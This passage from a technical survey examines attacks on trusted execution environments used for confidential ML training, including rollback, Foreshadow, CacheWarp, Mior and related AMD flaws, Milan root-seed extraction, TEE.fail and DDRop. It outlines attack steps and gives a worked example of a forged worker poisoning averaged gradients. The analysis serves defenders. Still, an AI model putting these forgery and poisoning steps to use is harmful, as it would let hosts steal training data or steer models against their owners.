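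Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the host's chance of forking the run at any point to at most one in 100 million. They assume ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, with a tenth of clients dishonest and a tenth of those available dropping out. The whole run then needs 1.29 million audits, so most clients never perform one. For each audit, a client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes.

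The figures depend on a trusted registry that keeps the share of fake clients low, and they get worse when few clients are online. If only half are available, the dishonest ones could all be among them and make up a fifth of the candidates, so the enclave needs larger groups. Phones must also be able to verify attestation reports. Takagi and Hasegawa expect this to be difficult across many kinds of device and suggest delegating it to an outside verifier.

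Auditing prevents the server from repeating a round, but the server still selects the clients for each round, subject to limits on how often each one may contribute. It can therefore still bias the selection.

### Comparing the defences

All the defences in the table assume that the TEEs are secure. The line counts exclude the aggregator and come from programs in different languages, so they are only a rough guide.

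| Defence | Prevents rollback | Honest parties required | After a crash | Trusted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing alone | No | The host | Resumes | Very little |
| Hardware counter | Unless someone resets it | None | Resumes on the same machine | Very little |
| ROTE | Unless the attacker resets every machine | None | Stops if a majority fail together | 1,100 lines |
| Narrator | Yes | A majority of hosts | Resumes | 5,100 lines |
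| Nimble | Yes | None | Stops if a majority fail together | 2,300 lines |
| DIST-FL | Yes, and limits dropped updates | A majority of hosts | Stops if a majority fail together | Not reported |
| Client auditing | Yes, except for a chance of one in 100 million | Most clients | Resumes with a new enclave | 700 lines |

The entries for Narrator and ROTE follow Takagi and Hasegawa's analysis. Narrator's machines can restore their own saved state, which makes recovery easier but lets an attacker who controls most of them roll the whole group back.

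DIST-FL's approach fits best for a few hospitals that distrust one another, because each can run a server and none has to rely on a single operator. Random auditing is of little use with so few participants, though all of them could audit every round. Auditing is the better choice when one company runs a system with millions of phones, because that company would own every server in a replicated ledger. If the only concern is replay, Nimble is simpler than either.

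*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that defences which only allow a program's state to move forward also block the rollbacks that honest administrators need after data corruption or a configuration error. Its framework, Rebound, permits a return to an earlier state when a policy authorises it. In federated training, that policy would also have to account for what the aggregator has already published. A team that goes back from round 8 to round 5 can discard the faulty model, but it cannot recover the privacy budget used in rounds 6 to 8, and repeating those rounds uses more.

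## Host software that breaks the isolation: from Foreshadow to Mior

A host can replay old state or watch memory accesses even when the TEE works as designed. Flaws in the processor or its firmware may also let the host read the TEE's memory, change its results or forge its attestation report. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found flaws that a host can exploit through software alone.

### Secrets left in the cache

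Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues disclosed *Foreshadow* in August 2018. An enclave's data is unencrypted in the processor's cache, and processors run instructions before they finish checking whether the program may use the data. In Foreshadow, the host marks one of the enclave's pages as absent and tries to read it. The processor blocks the read, but only after passing the cached value to the next instructions. It discards their results, but they have already loaded a line whose position depends on the value, and that line stays in the cache. The host finds the line by timing its own reads, and so learns the value.

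The researchers used this method on Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports, and extracted its private key. The key let them sign a report for any program, including one running outside an enclave. Intel had designed the signatures to hide which machine produced them, so a single stolen key cast doubt on reports from every SGX machine. Intel released new microcode (the updatable code inside the processor) that clears the cache when an enclave stops running, and gave patched machines new attestation keys.

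A related weakness in AMD's processors became public in November 2026. *SKYFALL* explains that these processors use a short hash of an item's address to guess where the item is in the cache, before checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker who reads an address of its own whose hash matches that of a victim's address can briefly receive the victim's data.

AMD had already added defences after researchers disclosed similar attacks in July 2025, but those defences left a gap. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a hypervisor can make a confidential VM fail to start after the processor has cached part of the VM's saved state. The processor then skips the usual clean-up. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used this to recover register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. A host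 with such a key could read any training records the VM stores on disk.

To leak the key, the researchers changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The test therefore shows that the leak can expose the key, but not how easily an attacker could catch the right moment. The researchers say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to single-step the VM until the key appears in the registers.

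### Wrong results from the right program

An enclave can run the approved program and still compute the wrong answer. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this in *Plundervolt*, disclosed in December 2019. Intel processors had an undocumented control that let the operating system lower their voltage. If the voltage is slightly too low, some circuits don't finish in time, and multiplication is among the first operations to fail. The researchers found settings at which multiplications inside an enclave returned wrong results while the rest of the machine kept running.

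Suppose a worker multiplies 77 by 256 and should get 19,712. If the fault flips the bit worth 32,768, the worker gets 52,480. SGX's memory protection does not detect this, because the number is already wrong when it leaves the processor core, and the processor then encrypts and protects it like any other.

A host could use such faults to corrupt a gradient. Planting a chosen backdoor would be much harder, because the host has little control over which bits flip. The researchers used the faults to recover encryption keys, which can take only one wrong result. Intel's fix disabled the voltage control, and attestation can confirm that the machine has the fix.

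*CacheWarp*, which Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues disclosed in 2023, breaks freshness on AMD machines while a VM is running. A processor normally keeps new values in its cache before writing them to memory, but one privileged instruction empties the cache without writing anything back. If the hypervisor runs this instruction at the right moment, the VM loses its latest writes and continues with the old values.

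For example, an aggregator might add updates of 2, 4 and 9 to a running total. If the host discards the last write, the total drops from 15 back to 6, and the average of the three updates becomes 2 instead of 5. The host needs no saved state and doesn't restart the program, so the ledgers that prevent rollback would not help. The researchers used lost writes to log in to a VM without a valid password and to gain administrator rights, but they didn't attack a training program.

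AMD released microcode for its third EPYC generation, the first with SEV-SNP. It offered no fix for the two earlier generations, whose confidential VMs never had an integrity guarantee. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes a later attack by the same researcher that lets an attacker manipulate data in confidential VMs and, under certain conditions, take control of them. The attack affects all AMD processor generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD has released updates.

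### How Mior left AMD's ownership table unset

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a table of page owners, the Reverse Map Table (RMP), to keep the host from changing a VM's memory. The hardware checks this table before allowing an access.

The table is in ordinary main memory, so some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) point out in *RMPocalypse* that at start-up, nothing in the table protects it until those entries are written. AMD has the chip's security processor write them, and that processor runs only firmware signed by AMD. If the processor's first entries never reach the table, the host can write the entries itself.

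Mior, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, prevents those entries from arriving. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in this network determine whether an address leads to main memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The BIOS, the firmware that prepares a machine before its operating system starts, sets some of these rules because it has the information about which devices the machine contains. AMD does not trust the BIOS, since the host controls it, but still lets it set these rules.

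According to The Hacker News and the researchers' own summary, *Mior* (2026), the attack unfolds as follows.

1. The host runs a modified BIOS that leaves the routing rules unlocked.
2. The hypervisor changes the rules so that addresses belonging to the ownership table lead to a graphics card under its control.
3. The security processor writes the table's first entries, which go to the card instead of main memory. The researchers believe that it then reads the entries back to check them. The card returns the expected values, so the check passes.
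4. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table is still unset, including the entry that protects the table itself.
5. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table and give itself access to pages that should be closed to it.

Control of the table leads to control of everything that depends on it:

| What the page holds | What its entry should enforce | What the host gains by changing the entry |
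|---|---|---|
| The ownership table | The host cannot write to it | Control of the other entries |
| A VM's security settings and measurement | The host cannot write to it | The ability to turn on debugging or replace the measurement |
| A VM's own data | Only that VM can write to it | The ability to overwrite or swap encrypted memory |

The second row explains how the host can both read memory and forge reports. For each confidential VM, the security processor keeps a control page with the VM's settings and launch measurement. The processor encrypts the page, but only the ownership table stops the host from overwriting it, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED*, an earlier attack on that table.

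One of the settings allows debugging, which lets the host have the security processor decrypt or encrypt any part of the VM's memory. The attestation report includes this setting, so a careful client would refuse a VM that allows debugging. But the host can wait until the client has checked the report and then turn debugging on.

Suppose a hospital checks the aggregator's report and sends its update, and the host then enables debugging. The host can now read the update and have the security processor encrypt a false running total into the aggregator's memory. The aggregator reads that total as its own data because it is encrypted with the right key. In the Mior tests, the researchers gained this access in all 1,000 attempts.

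The host forges reports by changing the measurement on the control page. The security processor computes the measurement once, when the VM starts, and copies the stored value into later reports. The researchers copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose reports then described the harmless one. The signature on such a report is genuine, because an AMD processor signed it with its own key. A client's other checks don't expose the forgery either, because the malicious program can include the client's nonce and its own public key, just as the real aggregator would.

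Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional AMD feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a VM's memory, but not from changing the ownership table.

The researchers tested only one processor model, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors potentially affected but had no machine on which they could change the BIOS. The attack needs a graphics card, which is a small obstacle in machine learning because training servers usually have one already. The modified BIOS may be a larger obstacle, because some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. But Schlüter and colleagues note that large cloud companies often have their own motherboards, and that SEV-SNP does not interact with this firmware protection. A client therefore can't tell from an attestation report whether the BIOS has been modified.

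### Three related attacks on the security processor

Mior followed three other attacks that exploit the same network, also found by the same researchers. All three let a hypervisor read and change a VM's memory but differ in how they mislead the security processor.

Fabricked also leaves the ownership table unset. A malicious BIOS skips the two commands that would lock the routing rules, and the hypervisor then diverts the security processor's writes away from main memory. The processor's firmware checked that the table was in main memory but not that the rules were locked. The researchers could not read the encrypted debugging setting, but they could scramble it repeatedly until it switched on by chance. Switching it on took two attempts on average and less than two milliseconds, and the VM could not detect the failed attempts.

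*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which the hypervisor redirects the security processor's writes into control registers that the hypervisor may not change itself. The registers accept the writes because they come from the security processor. The attack turned off the protection that keeps devices out of confidential VMs' memory, so any device with direct memory access could read or change that memory.

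*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changes a setting so that the security processor ignores the contents of the main processor's cache. The security processor may then read an old value from memory while the cache holds a newer one, or write a correct value to memory that the cache later overwrites. The effect resembles CacheWarp's lost writes, except that the lost writes are the security processor's rather than the VM's. A host can use this to forge the control page.

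*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to a change in who counts as an attacker. On ordinary servers, the BIOS and the hypervisor are trusted to set up the network correctly. Confidential computing treats both as hostile but still lets them configure much of the network. It spans dozens of components with many interdependent settings, so nobody can test every combination.

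AMD can correct each flaw separately, and Schlüter and colleagues explain how the security processor could check the lock that Fabricked skips. Mior is independent of Fabricked and its fix. One research group found four distinct flaws in little more than a year, so it would be unwise to assume they were the last.

### A security review of Intel TDX

Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX, which has a different design without a separate security processor like AMD's. This is only weak evidence that TDX has no comparable flaws. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how Intel checks its internal network but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

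The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review of version 1.5 of the TDX Module on which Intel and Google cooperated. The reviewers had access to the module's source code and a test machine, and used Google's Gemini model to help look for flaws. They found one flaw that let a malicious hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM, and four others that could leak the module's confidential memory to a hypervisor or another VM.

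Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, largely to support two features. One of them, live migration, moves a running VM to another machine. The hypervisors at both ends handle the VM's encrypted state during the move, and the module has to stop them from reading or altering it. The module must also ensure that only one copy of the VM runs afterwards, since a second copy would make cloning attacks possible. Migration lets an operator repair a server without stopping a long training job. It also gives the host a second way to create a confidential VM, which Intel has to protect as carefully as the first.

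Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the platform. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The review did not cover leaks through memory access patterns, the program that manages migration, or the source code of the component that checks the machine's configuration. That component had stopped Schlüter and colleagues.

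### When a report of updated firmware proves nothing

Rejecting reports from older firmware protects a client only if that firmware cannot pass itself off as newer. AMD's versioned signing keys are meant to ensure this. The chip derives them all from one secret, the root seed. Write $s_{255}$ for the root seed and $H$ for a hash function that nobody can run backwards. The chip computes

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

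and derives the key for firmware version $v$ from $s_v$. Version 12 comes from the root seed after 243 hashes, and version 10 after 245. Newer firmware can derive the older key by hashing twice more. Someone who breaks version 10 would have to reverse two hashes to get the key for version 12. The real chip repeats this chain for three layers of software: the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

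The version check is useful against Mior because the attack changes the measurement but does not affect the signing key. A vulnerable machine's report still contains the true firmware version, so a client that requires the repaired version will reject the report.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this check on EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed, from which anyone can derive the key for every version.

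Their attack has two stages. The first exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 without technical details. A host that can replace the firmware on the motherboard can use this flaw to run its own code on the security processor. The second stage exploits the fuses that permanently store secrets in the chip. AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use this write access to recover the seed. They tested the attack on the EPYC 7413 and needed no physical access.

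A host that has extracted the seed from a Milan processor can still forge a valid report when a hospital later requires the latest firmware. It can use the seed to sign a report with the latest version number, the approved measurement and the hospital's nonce, even if it never installed that firmware and no TEE is running. The signature verifies against AMD's certificates because the key is the same one that updated firmware would have used.

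Installing the update does not undo the theft, because the seed is fixed in the chip and a copy remains useful for as long as clients accept that chip's reports. Clients therefore cannot tell from the firmware version whether someone took the seed earlier, while the chip ran older firmware.

Shen and Qin reported the first stage to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first and published a security brief about it in May. Clients are safest if they reject all Milan processors, which they can do because AMD certifies each processor generation separately. Rejecting individual chips would work only if clients knew which ones someone had broken.

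The damage may also spread beyond one chip. When a cloud provider signs reports with a shared key, AMD protects that key on its way to each chip with the chip's own key. Someone with a Milan root seed could perhaps recover the provider's key too, though Shen and Qin's main demonstration concerns the chip's own key.

### Patches and the time they take

Most of these flaws have a software fix. The table lists the access each attack needs beyond control of the operating system or hypervisor.

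| Attack | Further access needed | Hardware | Maker's response | Can a patch close the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | None | Intel SGX processors up to 2018 | Microcode and new attestation keys | Largely, but programs sharing a core could still leak data |
| Plundervolt | None | Intel SGX processors with adjustable voltage | Update that disables the voltage control | Yes |
| CacheWarp | None | First three EPYC generations | Microcode for the third generation | Only on the third generation |
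| SKYFALL | None | AMD EPYC processors | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | Yes |
| Fabricked | BIOS | Tested on Zen 5 | Acknowledged, and since fixed | Yes |
| BreakFAST | None | Tested on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory in May 2026 | Probably |
| Staleus | None | Tested on Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Advisory | Probably |
| Mior | BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Tested on Zen 5 | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | Yes |
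| Root seed extraction | Stored firmware | EPYC Milan | Security brief on the first stage | No, if someone already has the seed |
| TDX Module flaws | None | Intel TDX with module version 1.5 | New module versions | Yes |

A fix protects a client only if the client raises the lowest version it accepts. AMD (2026) publishes the version numbers that a report should contain after certain fixes. Intel has a similar process, after which reports from outdated components show a lower security level.

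Choosing when to raise the minimum version is difficult. The Hacker News reported on Mior in mid-November, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. Server makers then have to prepare their own updates, and operators have to install them. A group of hospitals that demanded the repaired version at once might have no machines left to train on. If it waited, it would accept machines with a publicly documented flaw.

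The order of disclosure also favours the host. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, although in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, and clients had no reason to reject the affected firmware until the flaw became public.

A patch cannot restore confidence in training that finished before it was installed. An auditor's signed records from vulnerable machines still have valid signatures, but the host could have changed the program's memory between records. Retraining on patched machines would resolve this doubt, but it would require another full run.

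### One forged worker among ten

Suppose ten workers train a model together. Each receives a tenth of every batch, computes a gradient and sends it to an aggregator, which admits only workers with the approved measurement. Nine workers are genuine, but the tenth is either an ordinary program whose owner signed its report with a stolen Milan seed or a malicious VM on a machine vulnerable to Mior. The aggregator cannot distinguish the tenth worker from the others, so it sends that worker the current model and its share of the training data.

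Say the nine genuine workers each compute 0.2 for one entry of the gradient. The forged worker's owner wants the average of all ten to be −0.2, so that the model moves the other way. With $n$ workers, a target average $t$ and genuine values $g_i$, the forged worker has to send

$$x = n t - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i$$

which gives $10 \times (-0.2) - 1.8 = -3.8$. The owner doesn't see the other gradients, but can estimate them by computing a correct one from the forged worker's own share of the data. If that estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the worker sends −4.25 and the average becomes −0.245, which still reverses the step.

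The aggregator and the encrypted connections work as designed, and the model's owner ends up with ten valid reports for a model that the attacker has steered.

The aggregator can reduce the damage by limiting every value to between −1 and 1. The forged worker can then bring the average down only to 0.08, so the model still moves in the right direction, though more slowly. But with four forged workers and six genuine ones, the average falls to −0.28 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

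An attacker with a stolen seed can easily create those extra workers, because one seed can sign any number of reports. All of the reports would name the same chip, but that doesn't prove fraud, since a real server can run several confidential VMs. The aggregator could still limit each chip to one worker, so that the attacker would need a seed from a different chip for each forged worker. This limit would fail if the attacker had a cloud provider's shared key, which isn't tied to any one chip.

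Limits on gradients do nothing for the privacy of the training data. If the system shuffles the data before each pass and gives every worker a new tenth, the forged worker sees any given record at least once in $e$ passes with probability

$$1 - 0.9^e$$

The forged worker has received about 65 per cent of the records after 10 passes and about 88 per cent after 20. If each worker instead keeps the same tenth throughout, the forged worker receives only that tenth. Where hospitals train on their own machines and share only updates, it receives none of the other hospitals' records but still gets every version of the model.

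## Reading and dropping memory traffic: TEE.fail and DDRop

Processor makers can patch most of the flaws that a host exploits through software alone, but they can't patch against a host that opens the server and fits an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used an interposer to read encrypted memory traffic and steal the keys behind Intel's attestation reports. In September 2026, another group presented DDRop, which drops the processor's writes to memory. Both attacks are possible because Intel and AMD left out a protection that early SGX processors had in order to let TEEs use much more memory.

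### The counter tree in early SGX

Intel designed the first SGX processors on the assumption that only what was inside the processor package could be trusted. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how the design was meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and freshness of data in main memory, even from someone who could tamper with the memory.

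The processor kept a counter for every 64-byte block of protected memory and increased it at each write. It stored the encrypted block with a tag

$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, c, C)$$

where $a$ is the block's address, $c$ its counter and $C$ the ciphertext. A MAC (message authentication code) is a checksum that only someone with the key $K$ can compute.

Suppose an aggregator's running total is 6 and the block's counter is 41. The aggregator adds 9, so the processor writes 15 and increases the counter to 42. If an attacker then puts back the old ciphertext and its old tag, the processor recomputes the tag with counter 42, finds a mismatch and stops.

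To avoid this, the attacker would also have to set the counter back to 41. Most counters are in main memory too, because millions of them don't fit on the chip. But the processor protects each group of counters with a tag that depends on another counter one level up. These levels form a tree whose root never leaves the processor. An old counter would match only if the attacker could also restore an old root.

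The tree takes more work to check as memory grows. If each group covers eight counters, 256 megabytes of memory need a tree with eight levels, and a terabyte needs twelve. A read may require checks at several levels, and the processor's cache can hold only a small part of a large tree. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a replacement with less overhead, reports that enclaves were hard to scale beyond 256 megabytes. GPT-2's 124 million weights alone take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each.

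Intel therefore left the tree out of Scalable SGX, the later version for servers, and out of TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't have one either. All three rely on access rules to keep the host's software from changing a TEE's memory. The processor enforces these rules on software, so they have no effect on a device attached to the memory module.

### How equal ciphertexts reveal equal contents

Without counters, these processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. In simplified form,

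$$C = E_K(P \oplus X_a) \oplus X_a$$

where $P$ is the data, $E_K$ the cipher and $X_a$ a mask that depends only on the address $a$. The same value looks different at two addresses, but nothing in the formula changes between two writes to one address.

Suppose a training program stores the label of the current scan at a fixed address, with 1 for malignant and 0 for benign. For five scans, an interposer records these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

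| Scan | Label | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7A | 7A |
| 2 | 1 | 7A | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | C3 | E0 |
| 4 | 1 | 7A | 52 |
| 5 | 0 | C3 | B6 |

Without a counter, the attacker can see that scans 1, 2 and 4 share one label and scans 3 and 5 share the other, so learning the label of any one scan reveals all five labels. A counter makes every ciphertext different, so the attacker learns nothing from comparing them.

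The cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, and a ciphertext repeats only if the whole block does. Weights and gradients rarely repeat exactly, so this leak reveals little about them except when they are zero. If an aggregator clears a buffer before copying a client's update into it, each block that stays zero keeps its ciphertext, so the attacker can see which groups of four weights did not change.

Deterministic encryption also weakens oblivious programs such as Olive, because a dummy write leaves a block's ciphertext unchanged, so an observer can distinguish it from a write that changes the data. Kato and colleagues tested Olive on an older generation of SGX machine, whose memory encryption still used counters that hide this difference.

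Wilke explains in a doctoral dissertation that SGX and TDX stop the host's software from reading or writing ciphertexts, while SEV-SNP originally blocked only writing. AMD's later ciphertext-hiding feature blocks reading too. An interposer bypasses these restrictions because it reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus.

### TEE.fail and Intel's attestation keys

For TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a passive interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The device reads memory traffic without changing it. It cost less than $1,000 using second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a host already has, to decide when the TEE runs and which data passes through the monitored module.

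The researchers targeted an Intel enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys and on which both SGX and TDX reports depend. The enclave signs with ECDSA, so anyone who learns the secret number used for one signature can calculate the private key. During signing, the program reads this number a few bits at a time and uses them to choose an entry from a table. Deterministic encryption made the entries recognisable, so the researchers could tell which one the program had chosen, learn the corresponding bits, and recover the private key from a single signing operation.

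The machine was fully patched and had Intel's best status, "UpToDate". The researchers used the machine's key to certify their own attestation keys, which they could then use to sign an SGX or TDX report for any program on any processor. A hospital could check the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version and find nothing wrong, because the certificates lead to Intel's root key.

On an AMD Zen 5 machine with ciphertext hiding turned on, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM. The code they attacked was constant-time, meaning its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. This protects against a hostile hypervisor that observes page and cache accesses, but the contents of memory still depend on the secret, and deterministic encryption reveals when those contents repeat.

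The researchers did not extract AMD's own attestation key, which the security processor holds outside main memory. VerifiableFL's design relies on that key, so it is less exposed than the prototype, whose virtual TPM signs with a key in the VM's memory.

### GPU work that passed NVIDIA's checks

A GPU's attestation report does not identify the program that controls the GPU, so Chuang and colleagues could combine a forged VM report with a GPU report from a different computer. They tested two applications, one that hosts notebooks for writing and running code and one that provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without any TEE protection.

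The attack didn't require breaking the GPU's encryption or stealing NVIDIA's keys. The researchers didn't test it on a training job, but a machine like this could join one as a forged worker and receive its share of the training data.

### Why one stolen key discredits many machines

As with a stolen Milan seed, someone who takes an Intel key from one server can sign valid reports for any number of ordinary computers. Intel's certificate identifies the platform it was issued for, so Intel could revoke it, but only after someone discovers the theft. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that the vendor may take time to revoke a certificate even after someone reports the problem.

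The stolen key also makes it harder to trust machines that nobody has tampered with. Every processor with this kind of memory encryption has the same weakness, and Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the encryption engine. Clients can respond to an ordinary software flaw by requiring newer firmware, but that doesn't help here because the key came from a machine that already had it. A client that knows nothing about a machine's physical security therefore has no reliable way to tell the machine's report from a forgery.

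Shared secrets spread the damage further. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which all the validating machines share one master key. They read a private key from the enclave on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge a report. With $n$ machines, each with an independent probability $q$ of falling to such an attack, the chance of losing the shared key is

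$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each of 100 machines independently has a one per cent risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 63 per cent. Gboard's key service also gives each machine in its cluster a copy of the decryption keys. Google's data centres are much better guarded than the homes and offices where a blockchain's machines may be kept, but each added copy still gives an insider another server to attack.

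### Three earlier physical attacks

BadRAM (2024) used a memory module that reported more capacity than it had, so two addresses pointed to the same physical memory. This let the host overwrite data it was not allowed to access. The researchers said that equipment costing less than $10 let them fake AMD attestation reports (ITPro, *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*), but AMD rates the flaw as medium severity (*Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*).

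Battering RAM (2025) created such duplicate addresses, or aliases, after the machine had booted and checked for them. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which uses a device that KU Leuven says costs less than €50. Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM let attackers read and write SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation on AMD machines.

WireTap (2025) was the forerunner of TEE.fail and worked on older DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key that could sign forged SGX reports.

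### DDRop and the missing writes

DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's aliases impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting the failure. The parts cost $159 per device when bought for ten devices, excluding labour and development. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, it runs at the memory's full speed, so it doesn't cause a slowdown that might attract attention.

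If the module discards the write of an aggregator's latest running total, the aggregator next reads the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to the previous total. The average then omits the last update, as in CacheWarp.

CacheWarp depends on a processor instruction that AMD could correct with microcode on recent chips, whereas DDRop exploits the memory encryption's lack of freshness protection. Early SGX would have detected the old data because the integrity-tree root stored in the processor would have reflected the newer write.

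De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on Intel and AMD machines. Their strongest results are on TDX, where they used dropped writes to take control of page tables, which translate a VM's addresses into physical memory locations. Because a hostile hypervisor could use these tables to redirect a VM's memory, TDX encrypts them and lets only the TDX Module change them.

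When a VM needs a new page table, the module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps the memory's previous contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into entries they chose. An attacker who runs a VM on the same machine can then map that VM's memory to any physical address. According to the researchers, this step works every time and does not require a software bug in the victim's VM.

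They used this access in two ways. The first was to change the setting that allows a victim's VM to be debugged. The victim's settings are encrypted with a key the attacker does not have, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits. Each attempt therefore had a 50 per cent chance of turning debugging on, and success took two attempts on average. With debugging on, the hypervisor could copy the VM's memory in plaintext and then restore the original settings. The VM kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

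In the second, they replaced the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM with that of a legitimate program, as the Mior researchers did on AMD machines. The TDX Module then produced a valid report with the false measurement.

After TEE.fail, the attacker has a key and can forge reports without a TEE. With DDRop, the key stays secret and Intel's own module supplies the false report, so the attacker needs a machine with an interposer, and replacing stolen keys would not stop the attack.

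### What TDX's two integrity modes stop

TDX has two settings for protecting memory against changes. The default, logical integrity, marks whether each line of memory belongs to a protected VM. If software outside the protected VMs overwrites a line, the mark changes and the processor raises an error when the VM reads that line. The optional setting, cryptographic integrity, also stores a tag calculated from the line's contents with a secret key.

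| Attack | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Host software overwrites a VM's memory | Detected | Detected |
| A device creates aliases, as in Battering RAM | No protection | Some protection, according to Intel |
| A device discards a write, as in DDRop | Not detected | Not detected |
| DDRop turns on debugging for another VM | Succeeds | Stopped |
| DDRop changes the measurement of the attacker's own VM | Succeeds | Succeeds |

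The tag stops the debugging attack because the attacker's VM and the victim's VM use different keys. If the attacker overwrites the victim's settings, the tag no longer matches when the processor reads them with the victim's key.

The tag does not stop the false measurement, because the attacker's VM and its control data share a key. When that VM writes a new measurement, the processor encrypts it and calculates a valid tag as it would for any other write.

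The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that researchers demonstrated the attacks on a victim's memory only under logical integrity. A hospital that worries about a hostile neighbour on its own server should therefore prefer cryptographic integrity. Cryptographic integrity does not help when the hospital is checking an attestation report from an unfamiliar machine, because the attacker can still give a malicious VM an approved measurement.

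### Replay protection in TDX

TDX does not detect replayed memory if the attacker has physical access, although descriptions of it often state that it detects replay. It stops the hypervisor from restoring an old copy of a VM's memory by ordinary software means, but it keeps no record that the processor could use to check whether a ciphertext arriving from memory is the latest one.

The confusion probably comes from TDX's optional tags. A tag shows that someone with the key produced the data for that location. In early SGX, the tag also depended on a counter, which showed that the data was current. TDX's tags do not include a counter, so an old block still matches its old tag.

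In the October 2025 notice that excluded replay by physical attackers, Intel thanked two researchers at the security company Fortanix. The researchers had described a potential attack that would need an interposer capable of replay. DDRop demonstrated such an interposer for DDR5 less than a year later.

Restoring freshness requires new hardware. *SecScale* proposes letting the processor use data before verification finishes and replacing the single tree of counters with many smaller trees of tags, which should reduce the delay. Chuang and colleagues say that stronger encryption for large memories needs more research.

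Software can make TEE.fail harder in the meantime. A news article quoted in the comments on Schneier's post describes adding random data to each 16-byte block so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. Programs would need more memory, and developers would have to change every part that handles secrets. The random data would not stop DDRop, because an old block that contains it still decrypts correctly.

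### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD kept physical attacks outside their threat models after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it places outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run code on the security processor. In December 2025, AMD released firmware against it as an additional layer of defence. The difference may be that firmware could address this attack, whereas deterministic memory encryption is built into the processor.

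De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. A technician or contractor needs only one short visit to install the interposer and can do the rest of the attack in software. Someone could also install a device or a modified memory module while a server is being shipped or prepared for use, and a government could compel a provider to give it access. A physical inspection might find the device, but a remote client cannot inspect the server.

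Flashbots, which develops technology for the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the gap barely matters to a company that rents from a large cloud provider, because the company has a contract, trusts the provider's security and can sue if something goes wrong. This fairly describes many business customers, but they are relying on the provider as well as the processor. A contract also offers limited protection when a court orders the provider to cooperate.

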